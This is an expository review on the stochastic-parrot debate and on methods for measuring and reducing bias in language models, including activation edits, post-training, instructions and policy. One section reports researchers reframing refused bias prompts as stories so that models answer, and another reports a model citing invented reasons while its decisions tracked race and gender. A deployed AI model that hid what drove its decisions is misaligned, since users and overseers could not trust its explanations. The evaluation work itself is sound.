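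Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested whether models can follow a description that conflicts with familiar word patterns. They described invented languages to GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and a Qwen model, which they ran with and without step-by-step reasoning. The prompts contained no examples of correct output. Each model answered each task 50 times. To check whether the models had seen the tasks before, they searched eight collections of training text for 19 strings from the prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts.

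In one task, models were given a list of letter pairs that are rare in English and had to write a story. One prompt presented the pairs as the building blocks of a new language, and the story had to be in that language. Another prompt listed the same pairs, but the story had to be in ordinary English. If models simply repeated what was in the prompt, the pairs would be about as common in one story as in the other. With GPT-4o, they typically made up 57 percent of all letter pairs in the new-language stories and 0.2 percent in the English ones.

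The hardest tasks required translation from one invented language into another. In one, the ending "-qw" marked the past tense in the first language but the future in the second, so copying it would give the wrong meaning. About 15 such rules applied at once. Another task had about 17 rules, and its correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On that task, Qwen with reasoning typically scored 0.65 for similarity to the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0. Qwen sometimes produced an exact match.

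Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that word co-occurrence and similar surface patterns can't explain these results. They call their findings an existence proof and make no claim of humanlike understanding. The conclusion is well supported for the better models, but less so for models that have only learned to predict text. Llama, the only such model in the study, used the rare pairs at a similarly low rate in both conditions. It did better than random strings on the easier translation task, but copying parts of the prompt might do so too.

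The study also tests a stronger claim than Bender and Koller made. They never denied that a model could learn abstract patterns, and the octopus in their thought experiment is very good at learning them. Every rule in the experiment relates one string of symbols to another, so someone who defends their definition of meaning can accept all of the results.

### Models that learn from more than text

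Bender and Koller limited the octopus argument to systems trained purely to predict text. They wrote that a model might learn some meaning from text paired with photos, from records of whether a conversation succeeded, or from programs that come with tests of their output. Today's leading assistants learn from all three kinds of data. Many are trained on images with text, and assistants are also trained on human ratings of how useful their answers are. They are also rewarded for writing code that works when run, which gives them the information about a program's behavior that was missing from the Java example.

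Bender partly accepted this in a May 2026 essay, allowing that models trained on images and text may meet the 2020 definition in a thin sense. "Thin" is reasonable, because a model that can find the dog in a photo has linked "dog" to something outside language but may still be poor at working out why someone mentioned the dog. Even so, the concession means the argument no longer rules out meaning for many of the assistants people use.

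In the same essay, Bender replied to experiments like the one with invented languages by saying that "stochastic parrot" is a description, not a hypothesis. That is a fair reply to people who treat the phrase as a forecast of what models will never do, but descriptions can also be wrong. "Trained to predict text" accurately describes how GPT-3 was made, but "haphazardly stitching together" sequences from the training data is a claim about how a model produces its output, which experiments can test.

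### What the capability results refute

Some of Bender and Koller's predictions about capabilities failed quickly. They gave GPT-2 the opening "Three plus five equals" and got wrong answers such as seven and ten. They argued that this problem was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. In May 2020 OpenAI reported that GPT-3, which was such a model, could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly after seeing worked examples. GPT-2's advice about the bear included "Take one stick and punch the bear", while current assistants give sensible advice.

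By 2026, AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The models could not have copied the solutions from their training data, because no one had found them yet. If "stitching together" is defined broadly enough to include discovering a new proof, it describes the work of mathematicians equally well.

These results don't challenge the definition of meaning. A computer can check a formal proof using only its symbols, so success in mathematics is weak evidence that a model connects words with objects or with a speaker's intentions. Similarly, Bender and Koller wrote that if models trained only on text came to translate as well as those trained on paired translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it could also mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. A critic can say the same about arithmetic, programming or any other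 task. This protects the claim from refutation but makes it much less useful, because the claim no longer predicts which tasks a model will fail.

The disagreement is therefore likely to last. In a 2022 survey, language technology researchers split almost evenly over whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the field as "deeply divided". *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) takes the sensible middle position that models can learn to reason by imitating and refining successful reasoning, even if they don't fully understand the concepts involved.

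Greater capability doesn't weaken the claim about accountability, and may strengthen it. Readers have more reason to trust a system that is usually right, so they are less likely to notice when it is wrong or unfair. Capable models can still be biased, as the lower salary recommendations for women in the Bocconi study show. Bender and colleagues wanted to increase demand for regulation, but *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* argues that the parrot image could reduce it, since people may see little need to regulate a parrot.

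### Was research effort misdirected?

Bender and colleagues also argued that enthusiasm for language models was misdirecting research. About 26 percent of the papers they sampled from three leading conferences since 2018 cited BERT. They said that raising BERT's scores took time away from work on methods that capture meaning, and on technology that needs only small, carefully chosen datasets and could serve more languages.

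Bender et al. had good evidence about the tests of that period. BERT did surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments, but its score fell to chance when researchers added negated versions of the items, so that certain words no longer gave away the answers. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, BERT had relied on shortcuts such as shared words, and it scored well below chance on items designed to defeat them. High scores on such tests were weak evidence of understanding, and the field was right to build harder ones.

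The charge looks wrong as a judgement about which research would lead to capable systems. Larger models, given further training, have since written software and proved theorems, and no method designed to capture meaning first has come close to matching them. Bender and Koller themselves wrote that researchers can be sure only in hindsight whether they have been "climbing the right hill".

The complaint about small datasets and neglected languages is harder to judge, because nobody spent comparable sums on the alternative. Bender and colleagues also urged researchers to focus less on leaderboards and more on how models achieve their results. That advice has proved sound. The Othello experiment, which is research of this kind, produced some of the best evidence against their description of what models do.

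## Reducing bias by changing data, internal representations or word choice

Debiasing is any change to a model, its training data or its use that aims to reduce a measured bias. A lower bias score doesn't prove that the bias is gone, because the method may have changed only what the test measures. One way to check is to measure the same bias with a test that the method's designers didn't consider. Some well-known early methods did badly when other researchers checked them this way.

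### Swapping words in the training data

Counterfactual data augmentation takes training sentences that mention one group and adds copies that mention another. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, give the example "the doctor went to the room and he grabbed the syringe", to which the method adds a copy with "she" in place of "he". A model trained on both versions sees the two pronouns equally often in this context, so its training penalty is lowest when it gives them the same probability. For religion, a program can swap "church" and "mosque".

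Swapping gendered or religious words without regard to context also produces nonsense. "She was eight months pregnant" becomes "He was eight months pregnant", and "the Church of England" becomes "the Mosque of England". A model trained on such sentences loses facts along with stereotypes. Developers can exempt words like "pregnant", but someone then has to decide which differences between groups are real. Swapping is also harder in languages like French, where changing a noun's gender requires changing the articles and adjectives around it.

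Word swapping can only change cues that are on its list of words. No list of word pairs will turn African American English into standard English, for example, so the method would probably not remove the covert bias that African American English triggers.

Few organisations can afford to retrain a leading model, so other researchers have tried to apply the same idea to models that are already trained. *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* reports that a simple version of this approach doesn't meet fairness requirements for individual cases.

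### Subtracting the gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues also used the gender direction they had found in word vectors to reduce bias. For every word that isn't gendered by definition, they removed the part of the vector that lies along this direction:

w′ = w − (w · g) g

Here w is the word's vector, g is the gender direction scaled to length 1, and w · g is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. Suppose vectors have only three coordinates, g is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and points towards the female words, and "nurse" is (0.5, 0.5, 0.7). Then w · g is 0.30 + 0.40 + 0, or 0.7. Subtracting 0.7 times g from "nurse" leaves (0.08, −0.06, 0.7), whose product with g is zero, so by this measure the word is no longer associated with either gender.

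Suppose "receptionist" is (0.3, 0.4, 0.8). The same subtraction turns it into (0, 0, 0.8). The cosine between the two words rises from 0.97 to 0.99, because most of what they share is in the third coordinate, which the method does not change.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that real word vectors behave similarly. They took the 500 words that leaned most towards men in the original vectors and the 500 most towards women, leaving out words such as "mother". After the subtraction, a program sorted the 1,000 words into two clusters by similarity alone. The clusters matched the original leanings of 92.5 percent of the words, compared with 99.9 percent before debiasing. Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier on the debiased vectors of 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. It identified the original leaning of 89 percent of the test words,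 compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

They also tested a 2018 method that trains new vectors and concentrates most of the gender information in one coordinate, which users can drop. The classifier was right 97 percent of the time on the rest.

These tests used the words with the strongest associations, where traces are easiest to find. Some of the clustering is legitimate, since nurses and caregivers do similar work and their vectors should be similar whoever does it. But Gonen and Goldberg's practical worry still holds. A program that screens CVs could learn to favour words typical of men's CVs, even if none of those words is closer to "he" than to "she". Debiasing would then make the problem harder to notice, because the standard measure would not detect it.

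### Making biased words less likely

Another approach leaves the model alone and intervenes when it chooses the next word. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, compute each word's probability twice. The first, p, follows the normal prompt. The second, q, follows the same prompt with an introduction stating that the text contains, for instance, hateful language about people's identity. A word that becomes more likely after the introduction is suspect, and its probability gets multiplied by

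e^(λ(p − q)).

The software leaves the probabilities of all other words unchanged, then rescales the full set to add up to 1. The constant λ sets the strength of the correction.

For example, a model might be given the prompt "The new neighbours are" (the figures here are invented). The probability of "friendly" is 0.10 normally and 0.04 after the hateful introduction, so the method leaves it at 0.10. The probability of "criminals" rises from 0.06 to 0.16, so p − q is −0.10. With λ = 10, the multiplier is e⁻¹, or 0.37, which reduces "criminals" to 0.022. If no other word has its probability reduced, rescaling gives 0.104 for "friendly" and 0.023 for "criminals". With λ = 100, the multiplier would be almost zero, but Schick and colleagues set a minimum of 0.01.

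They tried this on GPT-2 with 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. According to the toxicity classifier Perspective, the share of continuations that attacked someone's identity fell from 18.2 percent to 13.0 percent with λ = 10 and to 6.5 percent with λ = 100. Human raters judged continuations of 100 prompts with λ = 100. They also saw about half as many such attacks, and found the text slightly more fluent.

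The method makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the average penalty per token, so a model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. GPT-2's perplexity rose from 17.5 to 17.6 at the weaker setting and to 21.4 at the stronger one.

This method is designed to hide bias while leaving the associations in the model, so anyone who runs the model without the extra step gets the old behaviour back. That may be enough when the harm lies in the text itself. But the method also depends on the model detecting the problem, and a stereotype it fails to detect would get through. When Schick and colleagues asked models whether a text was, for example, a threat, the largest GPT-2 was right 73 percent of the time and the smallest did no better than chance.

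On CrowS-Pairs, the method lowered the overall stereotype score of all three models that Schick and colleagues tested, but the score for sexual orientation got worse in each model. They suggest this happened because both sentences in a pair can be demeaning. For example, one pair says that gay men can't be trusted and then says the same about straight men, so the method penalises both sentences.

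### Five methods side by side

Meade and colleagues compared five methods on BERT, GPT-2 and two similar models. Besides word swapping and self-debiasing, they tested two methods based on the gender direction. SentenceDebias subtracts that direction from a model's representation of a whole sentence. Iterative nullspace projection trains a classifier to detect gender, removes whatever direction the classifier relied on, and repeats the process with a new classifier. The fifth method, dropout, switches off random parts of the network during extra training, which is meant to disrupt unwanted associations.

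The table shows StereoSet's stereotype scores for GPT-2, where 50 is the ideal. The perplexities are for the versions debiased for gender.

| Method | Gender | Race | Religion | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7 | 58.9 | 63.3 | 30.2 |
| Word swapping | 64.0 | 57.3 | 63.6 | 35.3 |
| Dropout | 63.4 | 57.5 | 64.2 | 37.4 |
| Iterative nullspace projection | 60.2 | 59.0 | 64.0 | 42.5 |
| Self-debiasing | 60.8 | 57.3 | 60.5 | 31.9 |
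| SentenceDebias | 56.1 | 56.4 | 59.6 | 65.5 |

SentenceDebias lowered the scores most but more than doubled the perplexity. Since choosing at random also gives the ideal score of 50, some of the apparent progress may only mean that the model had become worse at language. Self-debiasing was the most consistent method and did little damage, but its improvements were small. Word swapping made GPT-2's gender score slightly worse.

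SentenceDebias also over-corrected GPT-2 on the religion items of CrowS-Pairs. The score fell from 62.9 to 35.2, so the model now ranked the less stereotyped sentence first in almost two-thirds of the pairs. There are only 105 such pairs, but an unbiased model would rarely score that far from 50 by chance.

Debiasing hardly affected how well the models did on standard language tasks after further training on those tasks. Meade and colleagues think the extra training let the models relearn useful information that debiasing had removed. If so, the extra training might also restore the bias, which would matter to any company that debiases a model and then adapts it to a new task.

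### Detoxification and minority dialects

Efforts to stop models from writing hateful text had a side effect on the groups they were meant to protect. Xu, Pathak and colleagues applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021). One method trained the model further on harmless comments, and the others used a classifier or a second model to steer or filter its output. All four reduced toxic text.

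The detoxification methods also made the model worse at harmless text, especially text that mentioned minority groups or was in African American English. With one method, perplexity on harmless tweets in White-aligned English rose by a factor of 2.1, while on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim" it rose by a factor of 4.3. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity on tweets in African American English was about three times as high as on equivalent tweets in White-aligned English. Strong detoxification with another method raised that ratio to almost 400. A few extremely unlikely words can inflate perplexity, but human raters also found that detoxified models strayed from the topic more often when the prompt was in African American English.

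Xu and colleagues trace this to the labelled comments that all four methods rely on. Crowdworkers who don't know the dialect often mistake it for rudeness, and many truly toxic comments mention minorities in order to attack them. A model that learns to avoid text like these comments therefore also avoids the dialect and the groups' names. Microsoft's chatbot Zo, for example, would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

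Johannes Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind reported a similar loss the same year, both for text about marginalised groups and for text in their dialects. The size of the effect in these older models is weak evidence about current assistants, but the same cause could affect assistants too if the people who rate their answers misjudge a dialect.

### Editing a model while it reads CVs

More recent work has returned to directions inside a model, but tests them on decisions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first gave each model real CVs from IT workers, with names and pronouns that signalled race and gender, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. The racial gaps were small, mostly below 2 percentage points.

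Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might supply, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. With the same four instructions, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o favoured Black candidates by about 7 to 9 points on average. The models also favoured women over men, though usually by less. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description was responsible, but deleting it made little difference.

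Asking the models for a sentence or two of reasoning removed most of the racial gap, but it returned when the researchers told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on 63 CVs when the name and pronouns changed, but its explanations never mentioned race or gender. It accepted one CV under the name Tamika Williams, citing long experience and transferable skills, but rejected the same CV under the name Todd Baker, citing its dated format and a lack of experience at modern technology companies.

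The prompts still lacked a detailed job description, so they were only somewhat realistic, but they showed that a model that passes a simple bias test can fail a more detailed one.

Karvonen and Marks then edited four open models internally. At each layer, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers ran the models on invented decision scenarios and averaged the activations separately for White and Black people, and for men and women. They subtracted one group's average from the other's, divided each coordinate by its typical variation, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction, u. The edit changes every activation vector v to

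v′ = v − (v · u − b) u,

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' average values along u.

Suppose the average value along the race direction is 21 for one group and 19 for the other, so b is 20. A CV that produces 21.3 and one that produces 18.8 are both changed to 20, and the rest of the vector stays the same. Bolukbasi and colleagues' formula would set both to zero. In early trials, setting the value to zero damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers, perhaps because zero was so far from their usual values.

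The table shows how many candidates each model would have interviewed when the prompt included Meta's description, averaged over the four instructions. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Model | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5% | 80.7% | 79.5% | 79.1% | 75.7 → 75.2 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3% | 58.6% | 66.9% | 67.1% | 73.2 → 69.5 |
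| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2% | 85.1% | 86.5% | 86.9% | 77.3 → 76.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% | 45.5% | 33.2% | 32.7% | 79.9 → 79.8 |

The edit almost closed the racial gap in all four models. Mistral accepted fewer Black candidates for interview, while Gemma-3 12B accepted both groups more often than it had accepted the favoured group before. Karvonen and Marks say that changes in acceptance rates mainly reflect the correction of bias, which fits Mistral's result but doesn't explain Gemma-3 12B's. An employer with a fixed number of interviews would have to make Gemma-3 12B stricter again and then check whether the gap had returned. Gemma-3 12B's exam score also fell by almost four points, a large loss for a model that is used for other work too.

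Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining bias was always below 2.5 points. This is true only of the averages, in which gaps in opposite directions cancel out. With one of the four instructions, Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points after the edit.

The edit also reduced bias from a cue it wasn't built for, which is the best evidence that it does more than hide bias. The researchers added membership of an alumni network to anonymous CVs, either at a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or at a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). Before the edit, Mistral favoured CVs with the historically Black institutions by 7.6 points. Afterwards, it favoured those with the mostly White ones by 1 point. A direction based on invented scenarios had therefore worked on real CVs and a different signal of race. Such edits don't always carry over to new settings, though. Karvonen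 and Marks cite an earlier attempt on two small models that cut racial bias by about half but worked poorly with other prompt templates.

The study measured decisions and did not test whether a classifier could still recover race from the edited activations, so Gonen and Goldberg's question remains open. Karvonen and Marks say they wanted to stop race and gender from influencing decisions without erasing everything the model knows about either, which is a more sensible goal for a hiring tool than complete erasure.

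The edit doesn't depend on which group a model favours, which is useful because Keita and colleagues found higher salary estimates for men. But an edit based on names and pronouns might not affect a model's response to descriptions such as "technical lead". Employers who use a commercial model can't make the edit themselves, since only the provider can access its activations.

### Two methods from 2026

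Gemma-3's lower exam scores show the risk of editing a model on every input. Lan and colleagues try to avoid this with Acmite, which changes the model only when a stereotype seems relevant. They compiled 3,953 gender stereotypes and paired each with a fair alternative. For the stereotype that women lack technical competence, the alternative is that competence depends on individual skill. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to minimize how much inserting a stereotype into the prompt changes the model's answer. During use, software compares each input with the list and switches the adapter on only if the similarity is high enough.

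The table compares Acmite with two other methods that edit a model's internals. BiasEdit alters selected parameters, and DSO adjusts selected parts of the attention mechanism.

| Version of Phi-4-mini | BBQ accuracy, ambiguous (%) | BBQ accuracy, disambiguated (%) | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet ss | StereoSet lms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.4 | 89.4 | 59.1 | 67.5 | 93.9 |
| Acmite | 89.5 | 90.1 | 55.6 | 64.4 | 93.5 |
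| BiasEdit | 67.0 | 74.4 | 53.3 | 71.2 | 74.6 |
| DSO | 90.1 | 89.9 | 60.0 | 66.5 | 93.5 |

BiasEdit had the best CrowS-Pairs score, but it badly damaged the model's accuracy and language ability, and its StereoSet score got worse. Acmite improved both stereotype scores and did little harm, although the model guessed slightly more often on ambiguous questions. The gains are modest. Judging from the percentages, CrowS-Pairs has about 320 gender pairs, so the improvement from 59.1 to 55.6 is a net change of 11 pairs. On Qwen3-4B, Acmite lowered the CrowS-Pairs score by 1.3 points and the StereoSet score by 0.5.

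Switching the adapter on only for inputs that resemble a listed stereotype protects performance on unrelated tasks, but it could miss covert bias. A CV with a woman's name may not resemble any stereotype on the list, in which case the original model would process it without the adapter.

In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) look for individual neurons (single numbers among a model's activations) that contribute to bias. They first find the words that most skew the model's guess about a person's group. For gender in Llama 3.1, the top adjectives were "gentle", "nurturing", "sensitive", "soft" and "sweet". They then estimate how much each neuron feeding the final layer contributes to the skewed guesses, and hold the neurons that contribute most at a constant value. They report StereoSet scores closer to 50 for Llama 3.1, without retraining the model or changing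 the prompt.

Their definition of success requires the model to be about equally likely to predict a man or a woman given a word like "nurse", which would misdescribe who works in nursing. The edit also comes just before the model chooses a word, so it leaves in place whatever the earlier layers have computed about gender.

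## Reducing bias through post-training and instructions

Most people who use a commercial model depend on the developer's post-training and their own instructions to reduce bias. Both can change a model's output about a group while leaving intact much of what it has learned about that group.

Suppose a model reads BBQ's maths question, where nothing reveals who is bad at maths. It gives "the girl" a probability of 0.50, "the boy" 0.30 and "unknown" 0.20 (invented figures). In preference training, developers reward the answers people prefer, and they usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model. The best result that such training can reach makes each answer's new probability proportional to

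old probability × e^(r/β),

where r is the answer's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. If both wrong answers get a reward of zero and r/β is 3.58 for "unknown", the training multiplies the weight of "unknown" by 36. After rescaling, "unknown" has a probability of 0.90, "the girl" 0.0625 and "the boy" 0.0375. The model now looks almost unbiased, but it still prefers "the girl" by five to three. Real training only approximates this result, and developers could change the ratio by rewarding balance between the two names. The example still fits what happened to GPT-3.5, whose covert dialect bias survived training on human feedback.

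### Eighty chosen answers

*Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021) describes an early test at OpenAI that used very little data. The researchers chose eight sensitive topics and wrote down the position a model should take on each. They then trained GPT-3 on 80 questions with answers by a professional writer, at most about 27,000 words in total. Seventy questions covered broad subjects such as history and technology, and ten targeted topics on which GPT-3 had done badly. One of the ten asked what makes a person beautiful, and the answer explained that standards differ between people, cultures and generations.

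Raters who didn't know which model had written an answer scored how well it matched the intended position. The trained models did significantly better on every topic, and the improvement grew with model size. Toxicity scores also fell, most for the largest model. A version of GPT-3 trained on passages from books and Wikipedia had toxicity scores between those of the original and trained models, so some of the reduction came from training on well-written text. On most tests of general ability, the largest trained model scored within 1 percent of the original.

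The raters scored agreement with positions the researchers had written, so the experiment shows that a developer can move a model towards chosen views, whether or not those views are fair. The training also produced new associations. The trained models described women more by personality, but one of the top words was "tomboy". The largest model linked Jewish people with intelligence, a flattering stereotype, and some smaller models still linked Muslims with terrorism.

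### Telling a model to avoid bias

Once models could follow instructions, users could ask for an unbiased answer. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested this at Anthropic on models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, asking the largest model to avoid stereotypes lowered its bias score by about 43 percent. When the model also had to write out how it could avoid stereotyping before it answered, the score fell by about 84 percent.

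In a second experiment, models filled in the missing pronoun in sentences like "The nurse notified the patient that _ shift would be ending in an hour". Without any instruction, the probability of a female pronoun correlated at about 0.6 with the share of women in the occupation. When the largest model was told to avoid stereotypes and reason before answering, it mostly wrote "their", and the correlation fell to about zero. When it was given the real percentages and told to match them, the correlation rose to nearly 1. An instruction can produce either result, but the user has to decide which one is fair.

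In the third experiment, models decided whether a law professor should admit a student to a class, and only the student's race varied. The largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to admit a Black student than an otherwise identical White student. When it was instructed to disregard race and given the reasoning step, it was instead 7 points more likely to admit the Black student.

The amount of preference training mattered as much as the wording. With the instruction alone, the largest model disfavoured Black students by 15 points after 50 training steps, treated the two groups equally at about 600 steps, and favoured Black students by 10 points after 1,000.

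Later the same year, *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) covered many more kinds of decision. The researchers had a model write 70 scenarios, including job offers, loans, parole and organ transplants, in which "yes" was always the good outcome for the person concerned. Varying the person's age, gender and race produced 9,450 questions for Anthropic's Claude 2.0. The researchers scored gaps between groups in log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability of "yes", because a probability already close to 0 or 1 has little room to change. A score of +1 is equivalent to raising a 50 percent chance of "yes" to 73 percent.

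Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and every non-White group in the test over a 60-year-old White man. It disfavoured people over 60. The racial gaps were much smaller when only a name signalled race, and for Black names the gap could have been due to chance.

Several added instructions helped. One of the best told the model that considering protected characteristics was illegal. Another also said that the details appeared only because of a technical quirk, and asked the model to imagine a profile without them. Each reduced the average score to about 0.15, and the decisions still correlated with the original ones at about 0.92. A score of 0.15 would still raise a 50 percent chance to almost 54 percent, a larger gap than GPT-3.5 showed between Black and White names in the 2026 hiring audit.

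The models from 2021 and 2023 are now obsolete, so their scores are only of historical interest. Researchers still use the methods and have since tested them more strictly.

### Answers from a blind copy

A high correlation with the original decisions is a weak standard when those decisions were biased. A better one is the model's own blind answer, which it gives when the text doesn't mention race or gender. Christian and Mazor (2026) used this standard in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, with 65 scenarios adapted from Tamkin and colleagues' set. The table gives the average distance from the blind answer, in log-odds.

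| Added instruction | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Don't discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Answer from a redacted version in the same conversation | 7.25 | 3.81 |

The instructions mostly narrowed the gaps between groups, although both models still favoured Black people under each of the first three instructions. But every instruction moved the answers further from the blind answers. In one scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 in log-odds. When asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's race and gender, it favoured women by 1.95. A large shift in log-odds doesn't always change the decision, so the table may overstate the practical effect.

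A more reliable method is to send the question, without race or gender, to a fresh copy of the model. When Christian and Mazor gave the models such a copy's verdict, the models mostly adopted it, and no significant gaps between groups remained. The models rarely used this option well on their own. GPT-4.1 consulted a copy in at most 35 percent of cases, and sometimes left a "he" or "she" in the question. An employer could use ordinary software to redact every question, but that would still leave cues in the wording, like those that usually revealed the intended gender in the Bocconi study's CVs.

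### Personas and selective training

Multi-Persona Thinking, a method Chen and colleagues proposed in 2026, has one model debate a question from several perspectives. For a question about a grandfather and his grandson, for example, the model answers once as each of them and once as a neutral member of the public. In each of three rounds, every persona then reads all three answers and revises its own. Finally, the model gives its answer without a persona.

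| Model and method | Accuracy, ambiguous | Bias, ambiguous | Accuracy, disambiguated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain question | 60.1% | 0.078 | 90.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, personas | 90.5% | 0.028 | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, plain question | 91.9% | 0.041 | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, told to avoid bias | 89.8% | 0.018 | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, personas | 98.6% | 0.003 | 87.1% |

The personas lowered bias without the loss of accuracy that a simple instruction caused in the larger model. In the smaller model, the improvement on ambiguous questions came from guessing less often. About 65 percent of its remaining guesses matched the stereotype, up from 60 percent. The method needs 13 responses per question, and it took the personas from BBQ's labels. In ordinary use, someone would first have to identify the groups involved, which is hardest when the bias is covert. Chen and colleagues tested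 only older models.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *I CAN DEBIAS*, looked for the weights that help a model avoid biased answers. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they identified small sets of weights whose activity differed between biased and unbiased answers, and trained only these on BBQ questions. Accuracy on new ambiguous questions rose from 67–76 percent to 97–98 percent, but the training questions came from the same benchmark, so the models may partly have learned its format. Scores on an open-ended fairness test changed by about 1 point or less. On a test of implicit bias, they rose by 2 to 9 points, which is better evidence of a general improvement.

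Zhang and colleagues also switched these weights off in the untrained models. Accuracy on ambiguous questions fell to between 2 and 5 percent, even though the weights made up less than 2 percent of all parameters. Switching off random weights left accuracy at 60 percent or more. Random guessing among the three options would get about a third right, so the damaged models were favoring answers that named a person. This fits the idea that a tendency to answer "unknown" masks learned associations that remain in the model. But a wrong answer could name either person, so the low accuracy alone doesn't show a return to stereotypes. Switching the weights off also reduced performance on other tasks by about a third.

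The same study weakens the older claim by Ganguli and colleagues that models need about 22 billion parameters to correct themselves, which *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) also disputed. When Zhang and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B again, using nearly the same instruction as Ganguli and colleagues, its accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 67 to 90 percent. Mistral 7B's accuracy rose only from 71 to 73 percent, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

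### Refusing the question

Post-training can also teach a model to refuse questions about people, which makes many bias tests useless. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) tested models that accept images on four sets of prompts, which asked, for instance, whether the person in a photo was a CEO or a secretary. GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 49 to 100 percent of the prompts, depending on the set.

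The researchers then attached the photo as a picture of the user and asked for a story about an imaginary person. No model refused. In all 20 models, the stories varied with the user's apparent gender and race. Characters were more often mechanics when the user was a man and nurses when the user was a woman. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how much the characters' jobs differed by the user's gender, GPT-5 scored 14.5, while the open models scored between 21 and 48. Part of each score is probably chance, since any two samples of 500 stories will differ somewhat in their mix of jobs. The difference between GPT-5 and the open models is still large, though Hirota and colleagues could only guess at the reason.

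### When a correction goes too far

Debiasing can over-correct, making a model favour the group it used to disfavour or ignore differences that matter. The law school experiment is an example of the first, and the hiring gaps in favour of Black names and women may be another. When told to avoid bias, the models that Wang and colleagues tested ignored legitimate differences between groups, such as religious headwear.

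People disagree about whether favouring a disadvantaged group is a fault. On one view, any gap is unfair, because if two applicants differ only in race, one of them is rejected for an irrelevant reason, whatever happened to other people in the past. On another view, a preference can make up for past injustice, or recognise that one applicant had to overcome more to earn the same CV. Ganguli and colleagues took no side, but wrote that a preference may be desirable where a decision is meant to correct historical injustice and local law allows it.

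The case for such preferences is weaker when they arise by accident. There is no sign that anyone at Anthropic decided that Claude 2.0 should favour non-White applicants, and the model also disfavoured older people. Even supporters of affirmative action would presumably want someone to decide who benefits and by how much. Tamkin and colleagues offered their instructions as a "dial" for adjusting these preferences and left others to choose the setting.

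A third group objects that debiasing imposes a political view. PALMS gives this objection some support, because the model learned positions written by two researchers, who acknowledged that these reflected an American perspective. But a model without post-training isn't neutral either, since it reproduces the slant of its pretraining data. The objection is therefore strongest against developers who make such choices without disclosing them.

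### The US order against "woke AI"

President Trump adopted a version of the third view as federal policy on 23 July 2025. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) a destructive ideology that puts preferred outcomes before truth. It cites an image model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings.

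The order covers only what the federal government buys. Agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accuracy and openness about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that doesn't fix a violation can lose the contract and have to pay for the model's removal.

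The order remains in force, and agencies are still implementing it. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, reports that the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, issued its own contract language for AI, effective 19 October. The Pentagon sent its purchasing officials guidance on the order the same month, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

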